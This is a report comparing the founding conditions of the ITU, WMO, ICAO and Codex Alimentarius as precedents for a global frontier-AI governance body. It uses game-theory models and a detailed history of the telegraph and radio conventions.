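# Lessons from the founding of technical UN agencies for a global AI body

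## The four agencies and the conditions to be tested

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Codex Alimentarius Commission write the technical rules behind phone networks, weather forecasts, air travel and the international food trade. All four belong to the United Nations system, and almost every country takes part in each. The oldest, the ITU, began in the 1860s with the telegraph, and the youngest, Codex, first met in 1963.

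Governments and AI companies are discussing a global body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the firms that build them. Many proposals borrow from older technical bodies. Founding conditions are much harder to copy than a charter, and they may explain most of the older bodies' results. A founding condition is a fact about the technology, the states or the firms that already held when governments set a body up. The useful questions are therefore how the four agencies came about, which conditions went with good results, and which of those conditions hold for frontier AI in late 2026.

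### What the four do

ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies. It allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and it develops the standards that let networks exchange traffic. By its own count, it produces more than 300 of these standards a year. An international phone call depends on both jobs. The two operators can connect the call because they follow the same standards, and the phones work because states have agreed who may use which frequencies. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations belong to ITU alongside its member states.

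WMO sets the terms on which national weather services share their observations, and its *Overview* describes that exchange as free, unrestricted and close to real time. WMO points out that a country running its forecasting models on its own data alone would get much less accurate forecasts and could not forecast as far ahead.

ICAO is where states agree on rules for international flying. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption. A passenger on a long flight may cross the airspace of ten countries without noticing, because crews and controllers along the route follow much the same procedures.

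The Commission compiles the Codex Alimentarius (Latin for "food code"), a collection of texts on hygiene, additives, pesticide residues, contaminants and labelling. Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex* describes these texts as serving both consumer health and fair trade. For example, Codex has a general standard for labelling pre-packaged food. Where the exporting and importing countries both base their law on it, a biscuit manufacturer can print one kind of label for both.

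| Body | First body in its line | Founding text | Joined the UN system | Members now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 1865 (International Telegraph Union) | International Telegraph Convention, 1865 | Agreement of 1947, in force 1949 | 194 states |
| WMO | 1873 (International Meteorological Organization) | WMO Convention, 1947 | 1951 | 187 states and 6 territories |
| ICAO | 1945 (Provisional ICAO) | Chicago Convention, 1944 | 1947 | 193 states |
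| Codex | 1963 (first session) | FAO resolution of 1961, World Health Assembly resolution of 1963 | Created inside it | 188 countries and the European Union |

ITU dates its founding to 17 May 1865, when delegates signed the first telegraph convention, though it took its present name only in 1934. WMO's forerunner was a non-governmental organisation. WMO began in March 1950, once 30 states had joined its convention, which a conference of weather service directors had agreed in 1947, according to WMO's *Milestones* (2010). For ICAO, the table gives the provisional body, which became the permanent one in April 1947. An air commission under a 1919 treaty had done some of the same work between the wars. The date of ICAO's UN status, October 1947, comes from SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety.

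ITU, WMO and ICAO are specialised agencies. Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and an agreement links it to the United Nations. *The Constitutional Background*, by the UN Chief Executives Board, cites Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, which provide for these agreements. The United Nations calls the agencies autonomous, and the General Assembly therefore does not run ICAO or write its rules.

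Unlike the other three, Codex is strictly a joint commission and only loosely an "agency". Two specialised agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created it, and its legal basis is an article of FAO's constitution, according to FAO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission (CJW-701)*. No state signed a Codex treaty. A country that already belongs to FAO or WHO joins by notifying the head of either organization. FAO houses the secretariat in Rome, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Who we are*, while member countries host most of the drafting committees and bear most of their costs. Codex belongs in the comparison partly because a global AI body might also have to start without a treaty.

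### The basic terms

A convention is a treaty, now usually a formal one among many states, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental agreements. A state that ratifies or accedes to a body's convention becomes a member state and takes on the duties in it. The convention also gives the body its mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. For Codex, the mandate comes instead from the pair of resolutions and the statutes attached to them. Member states make the decisions, while the secretariat, the permanent staff, prepares meetings, circulates drafts and keeps the records.

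ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation, and a Recommended Practice as one whose uniform application is desirable. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state whose own rules depart from a Standard must tell ICAO at once, in a formal notice called a notified difference. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, the treaty imposes no such duty for Recommended Practices, and ICAO only urges states to report departures from them.

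Elsewhere the labels don't reliably show whether a text is binding. ITU "Recommendations" are in practice the standards that let the world's networks operate together, but they are not binding. Codex "standards" sound like law but are optional until a country writes them into its own legislation. Even a binding ICAO Standard applies to an airline only through national rules, and ICAO treats interpreting and implementing its texts as each state's sovereign responsibility. Readers of a proposal for an AI body with "binding standards" should therefore ask which of these arrangements is meant.

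### What counts as effective

All four bodies have close to universal membership, but this does not prove that they work, because joining requires little of a state and does not show whether it follows the rules. In this report, effective technical governance means that states adopt the body's standards, that they follow them in practice, and that the problem they founded the body to address shrinks.

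Food labels show the difference between adoption, compliance and results. Adoption means that a country puts the Codex labelling standard into its law. Compliance means that the packets in its shops carry those labels, which depends on inspectors, laboratories and manufacturers. The result is that food harms fewer shoppers and fewer shipments are held at the border over labelling disputes. A country can adopt the standard in full but have no inspectors to enforce it. Results can also improve for reasons unrelated to the body. Better engines, for example, would have made flying safer even without ICAO.

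The easiest evidence to find is usually about adoption, and much of it comes from the bodies themselves. ITU, for example, reports that operators generally comply with its Recommendations because the texts are of high quality and because following them guarantees that networks connect. The first reason is ITU's opinion of its own work. The second is more convincing, because an operator that ignores the Recommendations ends up with a network that cannot exchange calls with others, so compliance needs no enforcement.

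The number of differences a state notifies is also an unreliable measure of its compliance. A state may file many because its aviation authority is conscientious, and a state that files none may have rules that fully match the standards or may not have checked them.

### Why the question is live

In July 2025 China formally proposed an international AI organisation, the first major power to do so according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). In that essay the international lawyer Jianyun Huang sketches a treaty body that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Its expert committees would be modelled on ICAO and ITU, and its binding safeguards on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) had already listed ICAO among six institutions that people cited in the 2023 debate on AI governance.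 *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, has the widest count of precedents, with 35 common examples and 24 that are promising but rarely explored. It puts ICAO in the first group and WMO, Codex and ITU (as a body that sets norms) in the second, although it also mentions ITU as an existing organisation that could take on AI work. The IAEA is by far the most popular model.

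Of the four agencies, only ICAO is commonly used as a comparison for an AI body. The neglect of the others is a little surprising, because Codex and ITU get governments to use common technical texts with almost no formal power over them, and formal power is what a new AI body would find hardest to obtain. Microsoft concluded from its study that people should worry less about which institution is the best analogy and more about which functions AI governance needs. That is sensible advice for designing a body, but it leaves open whether a body with all the right functions would be established. The history of how the four agencies were founded bears on that question.

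### Seven candidate conditions

The literature on international bodies and AI governance suggests seven founding conditions that might explain why some technical bodies work. Some of these hypotheses may be wrong or matter only for certain kinds of problem.

1. Gain from joining: each state benefits from common rules and loses by staying outside.
2. Leading powers inside: the states that lead in the technology are members from the start.
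3. Narrow mandate: the body handles technical rules and leaves the division of markets and power to others.
4. Earlier practice: an older body, treaty or working routine exists to build on.
5. Agreed measures: experts in different countries measure the subject in the same way and accept each other's results.
6. Industry backing: the firms concerned want common rules and have a defined place in making them.
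7. Outside enforcement: someone other than the body, such as a large market, makes breaking the rules costly.

Weather data is the clearest case of a gain from joining because, as WMO notes, no country can forecast well alone. Most of the other conditions already come up in arguments about AI, often as objections to particular proposals. On the leading powers, *International AI Institutions* reports an ongoing dispute over whether to include China. One side fears that a very broad membership will settle for the lowest common denominator, while the other fears that a regime without China will fracture. On the mandate, the review cites von Ingersleben's finding that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards.

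Roberts objects to copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, on the basis of earlier practice, because almost two decades of joint scientific assessments preceded the panel. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise what amounts to a problem of agreed measures. They argue that climate researchers have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, whereas people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data.

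Microsoft argues that industry should have a role because private firms are pioneering the technology. As one of those firms, Microsoft has an interest in this argument, but the premise is true. Industry's role in the older bodies varies widely. In Codex, companies often sit in national delegations, and outside organisations may speak at every stage except the final decision, which is reserved for governments, according to FAO's *The Commission*.

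A plan by Trager and colleagues, also in the review, relies on outside enforcement, with states putting up trade barriers against any jurisdiction that fails an international AI certification. Codex has a milder form of enforcement. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) has treated Codex texts as the benchmark for food safety, so a national rule consistent with Codex passes, and a country with a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically. The WTO link may explain much of Codex's influence today, but it cannot count as a condition of its founding because it came 32 years after Codex first met.

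### How far the evidence can go

Five kinds of evidence bear on the seven conditions, and they have different weaknesses. Theory can explain why a condition ought to matter, and for which kind of problem, but it cannot establish that the condition did matter in a given case. The founding histories give the order of events, such as whether manufacturers wanted common rules before a body existed or only came to accept them afterwards. But these histories come largely from the bodies themselves, and anniversary accounts tend to make success look inevitable. The agencies' later records document adoption, compliance and results, with the gaps already described. Statistical studies cover many organisations at once and can reveal patterns that no single history would, but they reduce each body to a few numbers, and states tend to join the bodies whose rules they would have followed anyway.

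Bodies that failed or stalled may be the most valuable evidence, because four successes cannot prove what caused success. If industry backed all four agencies but also backed most of the bodies that collapsed, its backing would not explain why the four succeeded, and studying the four in more detail would not reveal this. Four cases also cover at most four of the 128 possible combinations of seven conditions that can each be present or absent.

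The four cases are also not independent. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, and in 1947 the weather services' directors agreed the WMO Convention and ITU concluded its agreement with the UN. Whatever was special about those years therefore affected three of the four cases. Microsoft suggests that formal treaty commitments had a better chance then than they do today, and *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals based on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed since. If the end of the Second World War helped make these agreements possible, it would be an eighth condition.

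## What theory says about when common technical rules hold

Whether states keep a common technical rule depends largely on what each could gain by breaking it alone. In a coordination problem, all states gain by following the same rule, and no state gains by being the only one to break it. A cooperation problem is harder because, although all gain if all keep the rule, each gains more by breaking it while the others keep it. The standard model of a cooperation problem is the prisoners' dilemma. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) objected to scholars treating this game as the model for all international cooperation.

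Arthur Stein had drawn a similar line in 1982. According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Stein counted product standards and the conventions on radio and air traffic as coordination. He put arms limitation and the International Coffee Agreement, which shared out a market, on the other side. The division is rough, since a radio station that drowns out its neighbours across the border may well gain by breaking the rule. Still, it classes much of the work of ITU and ICAO as coordination, the easier kind of problem.

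### A rule that holds by itself

Suppose two states want to connect their telegraph networks and need a common code. State 1 uses code A and state 2 uses code B, so each would like the other to convert. The payoffs below are illustrative, and state 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 2 uses code A | State 2 uses code B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 uses code A | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 uses code B | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

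If both states settle on code A, State 1 gets 4 and State 2 gets 3, though State 2 would get 4 if both used code B. If either state then switches to B alone, messages stop crossing the border and its payoff falls to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true, with the payoffs swapped, if both settle on B. The agreement needs no inspectors, because a state that breaks it harms itself and everyone notices at once.

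### A rule that needs checking and penalties

Now suppose the two states are developing a risky technology and have promised to observe a safety limit that slows them down. Each can restrain itself or race ahead. These payoffs are also illustrative.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state 2 holds back, state 1 gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If state 2 races, state 1 gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. State 1 does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true of state 2. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Trust doesn't solve this, because a state that is certain the other will keep its promise still does better by racing.

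A penalty can solve it. If racing costs a state 2 points, racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, racing together brings −1 instead of 1, and restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. But no world government exists to impose the penalty. If only a state that restrains itself will punish a racer, state 1 does better to restrain itself when state 2 does (3 against 2), but when state 2 races, nobody punishes and state 1 does better to race as well (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and the states face a coordination game, in which their expectations of each other decide which outcome they reach. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that using trade to make states supply public goods such as climate protection also produces, at best, a coordination game.

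Penalties also require someone to notice the breach. A simple condition combines these parts. A state complies when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance of being caught and L is the value of what the state would then lose. Say compliance costs 10 and the chance of being caught is 0.1. A state with 200 at stake faces an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than 10, so it complies. A state with 50 at stake faces an expected loss of only 5, and it cheats. The dividing line is 100. Inspectors who raise the chance of being caught above 0.2 would bring the second state into line without any increase in the penalty.

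The condition assumes that the other states will act once they catch a violator. If they act only half the time, the expected loss of the state with 200 at stake drops to 10, and it no longer has a reason to comply. The condition also leaves out states that are willing to comply but lack the laboratories or inspectors.

Often a state that cheats stands to lose the agreement itself. Fearon models this case by assuming that once either side sees the other cheat, both give up on the deal for good. Whether the deal holds then depends heavily on how long cheating goes unnoticed. Take the racing payoffs above and a state that values each year at 70% of the year before. Keeping the deal forever is worth 10 to it. Cheating that goes unnoticed for three years is worth 9.9, counting the mutual racing that follows, so the deal holds. If cheating goes unnoticed for four years, it is worth 10.9, and the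 deal fails. More generally, Fearon shows that agreements are easier to enforce when states care more about the future, detect breaches faster, gain less by cheating and suffer more without a deal.

### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Fearon's main argument, however, is that issues should not be sorted into one game or the other. Nearly every agreement begins with a dispute over terms, like the one over codes A and B, and most then need enforcement. Only a very few, such as air traffic control guidelines, are largely self-enforcing. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to fight over its terms, because they will live with them for longer.

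Fearon's model puts a number on the delay. Two states split a value of 1 per year, and each holds out for its preferred split. If they don't settle at once, the expected wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are state 1's shares under the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, yearly losses of 0.5 each and a discount rate of 5%, they wait about 2.2 years. At a discount rate of 1%, they wait about 11. Snidal had also seen that a longer future could sharpen the quarrel over terms, but thought the stability of coordination would usually outweigh this.

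Real negotiations can drag on. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947, whereas 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut in the round of trade talks that began in 1986. This is weak evidence for Fearon's account, since more parties with more at stake would probably take longer on any theory.

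States have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unable to enforce, so existing treaties come disproportionately from areas where enforcement looked feasible. Studying only the agencies that exist will therefore make enforcement look easier than it is.

### Can technical work stay out of politics?

The political scientist David Mitrany gave the most optimistic account of technical bodies in *A Working Peace System* (1943). His theory, functionalism, holds that governments should hand particular tasks to international agencies staffed by specialists, with each agency's authority defined by its task instead of by territory. Nettey writes in *The Theory of Functionalism and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* that Mitrany expected collaboration in one technical field to spread to others, and people to gradually shift their loyalty from states to the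 agencies that served them.

Mitrany based his model partly on business. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) shows that he saw cooperation between private businesses as a pattern for governments to copy, and that he advised the consumer goods company Unilever on international affairs from 1943. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life and work, the people working on the UN Charter took his ideas into account, particularly in establishing the specialised agencies. Because functionalism helped to shape the UN system, the agencies are not a fully independent test of the theory.

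Nettey judged ICAO by this theory after its first fifty years. International flying was safe and very orderly, and Nettey gave much of the credit to functional cooperation, but thought it might still be unclear whether people would ever transfer their loyalty to such a body. Only the more modest claim, that specialists can agree on rules if governments leave them to it, matters for founding an agency.

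*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, an otherwise sympathetic French reassessment, faults Mitrany for suggesting that expert debate can resolve political conflicts. Mitrany assumed that agencies' policies would be "technically self-determined", meaning that the task itself would determine the policy. Theiler (2022) reports that several critics find this assumption antidemocratic and naive, and accepts the charge only in part.

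The assumption fails in the code example because codes A and B work equally well, so expertise cannot settle the choice. Krasner found the same problem in global communications, where states mostly disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and both codes lie on it. In Krasner's account, power determines which point they choose.

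Now suppose state 1 has a large home network and would still get 2 from using code A alone, while state 2 would get nothing on its own. State 1 loses only 1 by refusing code B (2 instead of 3), but state 2 loses 3 by refusing code A. State 1 can therefore hold out for code A, and state 2 does best to accept it. Once both use code A, the rule is as stable as before. Near-universal use of a standard is therefore no evidence that its terms were fair, or that experts chose it on its merits.

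Krasner also found that no common rules formed for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), because power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles. Rules did form for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where no state could settle the distribution alone, and they changed as power shifted.

Mitrany and Krasner disagree less if they are describing different stages. Governments may fight over a system's terms, and specialists may then run it smoothly for decades. But a body can run into trouble that neither payoffs nor power explains. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue that international governance is social as well as functional. They also argue that people who consider their national identity exclusive tend to see international governance as imposed by foreigners. A government that answers to such voters may stay out of a body that would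 benefit it.

### What a permanent body adds

*The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) inverts a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase to explain why states still want an organisation to keep rules, even if some rules hold by themselves. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) illustrates the theorem with a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Coase argued that the two owners would agree on the cheaper solution whether or not the factory had a right to pollute. If it had that right, the laundry would pay the factory something between the two sums.

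This works only if the law settles who is liable, both sides have perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds between states. International regimes, meaning shared rules and procedures for an area of policy, partly make up for this by providing information, supplying a standing place to negotiate and sparing governments from renegotiating the basics each time. These benefits also explain why weaker states, which compare membership with being left outside, join bodies that benefit them less than other members.

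Keohane argues that a lack of information is not a serious obstacle in simple coordination, where states have every reason to be open about what they want. It becomes one when a state has to worry about being cheated. He also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and that each new issue takes less effort to handle once a framework exists. He thinks a dominant power often matters when a regime is created, but that strong enough shared interests can produce a regime without one.

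Rules can be more or less binding. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has the authority to interpret and apply. States often prefer softer forms, which are easier to agree on and intrude less on sovereignty. The code example suggests that soft law works almost as well as hard law in a coordination problem, because the rule would hold either way. In the racing example, a soft rule alone doesn't change the payoffs.

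Governments need not write the rules themselves. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) traces the mix of public and private standard-setting to differences in the problems that standards address. *The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) finds that power in private standard-setting depends heavily on organisation at home. Firms do well if their national standards system gives them early information and represents them with a single position. For product standards, this favoured European firms over American ones, because the American system of many competing standards bodies fitted the international process badly. In accounting standards, where the United States had a single strong body, American firms had the advantage.

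### What the theories predict

Applied to the seven founding conditions, these arguments give different predictions for the two kinds of problem.

| Founding condition | Coordination problem | Cooperation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Nearly enough by itself to keep a rule going | Necessary but not enough |
| Leading powers inside | They set the terms and others follow | Essential, because one racer outside can undo the restraint of the rest |
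| Narrow mandate | Helps, but the quarrel over terms remains | Helps less, because restraint itself affects power |
| Earlier practice | Shortens the quarrel by making one rule the obvious choice | Helps with trust and reporting, but the temptation remains |
| Agreed measures | Needed to write the rule, hardly to police it | Essential, because they determine the chance of being caught |
| Industry backing | Firms may write and keep the rules themselves | Unreliable, because firms also gain by racing |
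| Outside enforcement | Unnecessary | Necessary unless losing the deal is penalty enough |

For a founder, the two kinds of problem differ most in how they affect membership. Cihon, Maas and Kemp describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which a body tends to get either many members or strict rules. This trade-off should matter much less for coordination, where members lose little by following a strict rule. Cihon and colleagues add that central bodies for new technologies are hard to set up when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when governments know much less than industry does.

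The founding histories can help decide between the theories where they disagree. If Mitrany is right, negotiations should have gone quickly once governments confined them to technical matters. If Krasner is right, delegates should have argued for the system their country already used, and the states with the least to lose if talks failed should have won. Keohane's argument implies that a body with a predecessor could start with less support from a dominant power than one without.

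The agencies' later records are more relevant to agreed measures and outside enforcement. An exporter that ignores a limit on pesticide residues saves money while its competitors pay to comply, so compliance with Codex limits should depend heavily on laboratories, border inspectors and demanding buyers. ITU's rules for connecting phone calls should need almost no such enforcement.

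## How the International Telecommunication Union was founded

In the early 1850s, a telegram from Paris to the German state of Baden had to stop at the border. A French employee in the Strasbourg telegraph office wrote it out on a form and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it into German and sent it on. ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements* describes this office and a similar one between Prussia and Austria. Both offices existed because each country ran its own telegraph system under its own rules.

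Governments first negotiated telegraph links one neighbour at a time. Prussia's territory was scattered among other German states, so it needed 15 agreements just to connect Berlin with its own frontiers. In October 1849 Prussia and Austria signed a treaty for a line from Berlin to Vienna, with a shared station at Oderberg. The line could not carry messages both ways at once, so Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

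Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony founded the Austro-German Telegraph Union in 1850. A year later the members agreed to connect their lines across borders, which made border telegraph offices unnecessary, and to use Morse apparatus on all international lines. In 1857 they put the rules least likely to change into a convention that only diplomats could amend, and the technical details into regulations that were easier to update. The ITU still divides its rules this way.

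France and several neighbours set up a western union in 1855 on nearly the same terms, and Belgium, France and Prussia negotiated treaties linking the two groups. By 1861 eleven more states had joined the 1858 treaty. Depending on its route, a telegram could now fall under any of three conventions with slightly different terms, or under several in turn.

Charges were a separate difficulty. In an 1885 speech reprinted in ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015), Carsten Tank Nielsen, who ran Norway's telegraphs, recalled that administrations had kept domestic rates low and balanced their budgets by charging as much as possible for international and transit traffic. Adopting a common code is a coordination problem, but setting transit charges is closer to a cooperation problem, because each administration gained by overcharging for its neighbours' telegrams while all of them lost when foreign traffic was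 expensive.

### Paris, 1865

In 1864 the government of Napoleon III invited European states to Paris to negotiate a single telegraph treaty. The conference opened on 1 March 1865 and worked from a complete French draft. The French foreign minister, Edmond Drouyn de Lhuys, chaired it, but the ambassadors left the details to a committee of senior telegraph officials, which met 16 times in under six weeks. Delegations differed in size, so the Swiss envoy proposed one vote per country, and the others agreed.

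Twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention on 17 May 1865. Seven were German: Prussia, Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover, Württemberg, Baden and Hamburg. The other thirteen were France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Greece, Turkey, Russia, Denmark and Sweden-Norway. Denmark and Prussia had been at war until the year before. By ITU's count, only 11 of the treaty's 63 articles were new.

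The 1865 Paris telegraph convention, reproduced in full in ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)*, set the same price for every telegram sent by the same route between two given states, wherever in those states it began and ended. The basic rate covered 20 words, and each additional ten words or part of ten added half the basic rate, so a 35-word telegram cost twice the basic rate. The franc became the common unit for tariffs, with fixed equivalents such as 8 Prussian silbergroschen or 25 Russian kopecks. Morse apparatus stayed in use "provisionally".

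Anyone could send an international telegram, and governments promised to protect its secrecy. But each government could stop a private message that looked dangerous to the state, or suspend the service altogether, so states got a working network while giving up very little political control.

Some states also wanted exceptions to the single rate. According to *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), an account based on the minutes, Russia agreed to come only if the others made allowance for its enormous, thinly populated territory. Turkey made a similar reservation for its Asian provinces. The treaty satisfied these states by letting any state divide its territory into at most two rate zones, without reopening the principle of a single rate.

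In Paris, 20 states agreed on a treaty in eleven weeks, which is fast. The earlier treaties probably helped more than keeping politics out of the talks. The delegates were largely merging texts that their own governments had signed, and both regional unions already used Morse, so nobody had to give up a system. The speed also fits Mitrany's view that technical talks go well if governments keep politics out of them. At the last meeting, Drouyn de Lhuys told the delegates that signing would not affect political relations between their governments.

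Britain, which had the only other important network in Europe, was absent. France had not invited it, because private companies ran the British telegraphs and the government had no service of its own to commit. The French expected the companies to follow the treaty's rules anyway, and the treaty gave them a reason to. Members promised to impose the rules, as far as possible, on companies holding their concessions, and the international tariff excluded the offices of any state or company that refused them.

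The British Post Office took over the inland telegraph companies in 1870, and Britain signed the revised convention at Rome in January 1872. Two officials from British India's telegraphs also signed, and one of them, Major Bateman-Champain, signed for Persia as well.

### A bureau in Berne and a voice for companies

France had also wanted a permanent commission with one delegate from each member, the only French proposal that the Paris conference rejected. Three years later, at Vienna, the members accepted a more modest Swiss plan for a bureau in Berne to handle the union's paperwork.

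According to ITU's *The International Telegraph Convention*, the Rome text of 1872, the bureau collected information, prepared tariffs and statistics, studied questions that members sent it and published a journal in French. It also circulated proposals to change the regulations, and announced a change only once every administration had agreed. One member's telegraph administration supervised the bureau, and all members shared its cost. The bureau had too little power to threaten any member, which is presumably why members approved it after the commission had failed.

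Private companies joined international telegraph agreements in stages. The Austro-German union opened its agreements to some of them in the late 1850s. According to ITU, companies could accede to the convention from 1868. The Rome conference let them speak but not vote, and left the chair of each conference to decide which companies could attend, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871)*. The Rome text also required states to make companies accede if their lines linked two or more members, as far as the companies' concessions allowed. Governments could therefore use licences to bring in firms that might have preferred to stay out.

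### Marconi and the duty to connect

Radio had a leading firm that gained from keeping networks apart, a problem telegraph officials had not faced. Guglielmo Marconi's company supplied wireless equipment to ships and coast stations and refused to exchange messages with ships that used a competitor's equipment. By one account, the German emperor called the first radio conference after a Marconi coast station refused to communicate with his brother, Prince Heinrich, whose ship used a rival firm's equipment.

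Marconi's refusal to answer ships with rival equipment made commercial sense. Suppose 80 of the 100 coast stations on a shipping route belong to Marconi and 20 to rivals, who answer everyone. A ship with Marconi equipment can reach all 100, while a ship with other equipment can reach only 20. Shipowners will buy from Marconi even if a rival's set is better and cheaper. If every station has to answer every ship, both ships can reach all 100, and the firms have to compete on price and quality.

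Germany hosted a preliminary conference in Berlin in 1903. One ITU document from the conference contains a draft rule that would have required governments to license only operators that accepted the common conditions, and to exclude firms in non-member countries that refused to communicate with other systems. The full conference met in October 1906, and 27 countries (counting Austria and Hungary separately) signed a convention on 3 November.

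*Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906) is the fullest account. Tower, the American ambassador, was reporting his own delegation's work to his superiors and gives it most of the credit, so his version of who persuaded whom needs some caution. But the texts he enclosed are the official ones.

Germany's draft required coast stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of which system either used. Britain and Italy had contracts with Marconi that forbade this. Opponents argued that different systems could not communicate effectively and that well-run systems would suffer interference. The Americans replied that their navy had tried several systems over three years, was then using eight, and was satisfied with the results. This evidence undercut the technical objections, leaving the contracts as the remaining objection.

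The delegates kept the duty to serve everyone but allowed exceptions for the contracts. A government could exempt particular coast stations if it opened others in the same area that served everyone, though 18 signatories declared at once that they would never use this exemption. Italy signed on the understanding that it would not ratify until its Marconi contracts ended, or until an earlier date if it could negotiate one. To protect new inventions, the delegates allowed systems that by their nature could not communicate with others, but they banned devices whose only purpose was to block communication.

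The United States also wanted the same duty to apply to communication between ships, which caused a worse fight. At first it stood alone. According to Tower, the chief British delegate said his side "would fight us tooth and nail". Britain later offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, and Germany suggested adding navigation. The Americans refused both compromises and won by an almost unanimous vote. Britain then came close to leaving, so the conference moved the duty into a supplementary agreement, which 21 countries signed. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign it.

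Britain wanted extra votes for its colonies, and the Americans warned that they would claim more for their own territory if anyone else got them. The convention gave each country one vote but let later conferences count colonies as countries, with a limit of six votes per government.

Joining the convention had clear advantages, because each member could set its own terms for accepting messages from stations outside it, and coast stations connected to telegraph systems that governments mostly owned or licensed. The UK Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909) dates the British ratification to 30 June 1908, the day before the convention took effect. The United States, which had fought hardest for the duty to exchange messages regardless of radio system, did not ratify until April 1912.

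### What the Titanic changed

The radio conference that opened in London in June 1912 was planned before the Titanic sank on 15 April. Delegates in Berlin had already accepted a British invitation to meet in London in 1911, and the meeting took place a year late. Marconi's policy did not keep other ships from answering the Titanic's distress calls. The Berlin convention already required every station to answer distress calls and give them absolute priority, and several ships did answer. The Californian, which was closer than the ship that picked up the survivors, did not respond because its only radio operator had gone to bed.

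The London conference moved ships' duty to communicate with each other into the main convention, and Britain accepted it. The conference also set rules for how long ships' operators had to keep watch, which addressed the failure on the Californian more directly. The Titanic disaster must have made any refusal to exchange messages at sea very hard to defend in public. But Britain's interests had already changed, because the Post Office had bought Marconi's British coast stations in 1909. Both the purchase and the disaster made Britain more likely to accept the duty, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

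### The merger and the reform of 1947

The radio convention was legally separate from the telegraph union. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* notes that the Berlin meeting was not an official conference of the union, but the Berne bureau agreed to do administrative work for it. One office therefore served both treaties for a quarter-century, until governments merged them at Madrid in 1932.

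The technical work had grown in the meantime. Governments created a committee for long-distance telephony in 1924, one for the telegraph in 1925 and one for radio in 1927, according to *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026). Companies were closely involved in these committees, which wrote technical advice. The committees' successors are today's study groups.

In 1947 governments met in Atlantic City and gave the union most of its modern structure. They agreed on its place in the UN system, created an elected council to oversee it between conferences, and ended Swiss supervision of its bureau. The secretariat moved to Geneva the following year.

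The most ambitious change was the International Frequency Registration Board. Radio frequencies cause a conflict that phone standards don't, because two neighbouring countries may want the same frequency and each would like the other to move. Until 1947, states told the Berne bureau which frequencies their stations used, and the bureau published the list. The new board had 11 members, who acted as independent experts rather than national delegates. They checked each new claim against the rules and existing users before entering it in a master register. An entry with a favourable finding gave a station international recognition and a claim to protection from interference. The board could not shut down a transmitter, so a state that ignored it faced only complaints and, possibly, interference in return.

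In 1992, members replaced the board and technical committees with three sectors, for radio, standards and development. The 1906 rules have since grown into the Radio Regulations, which are over 1,000 pages long, according to ITU.

### How a Recommendation is made

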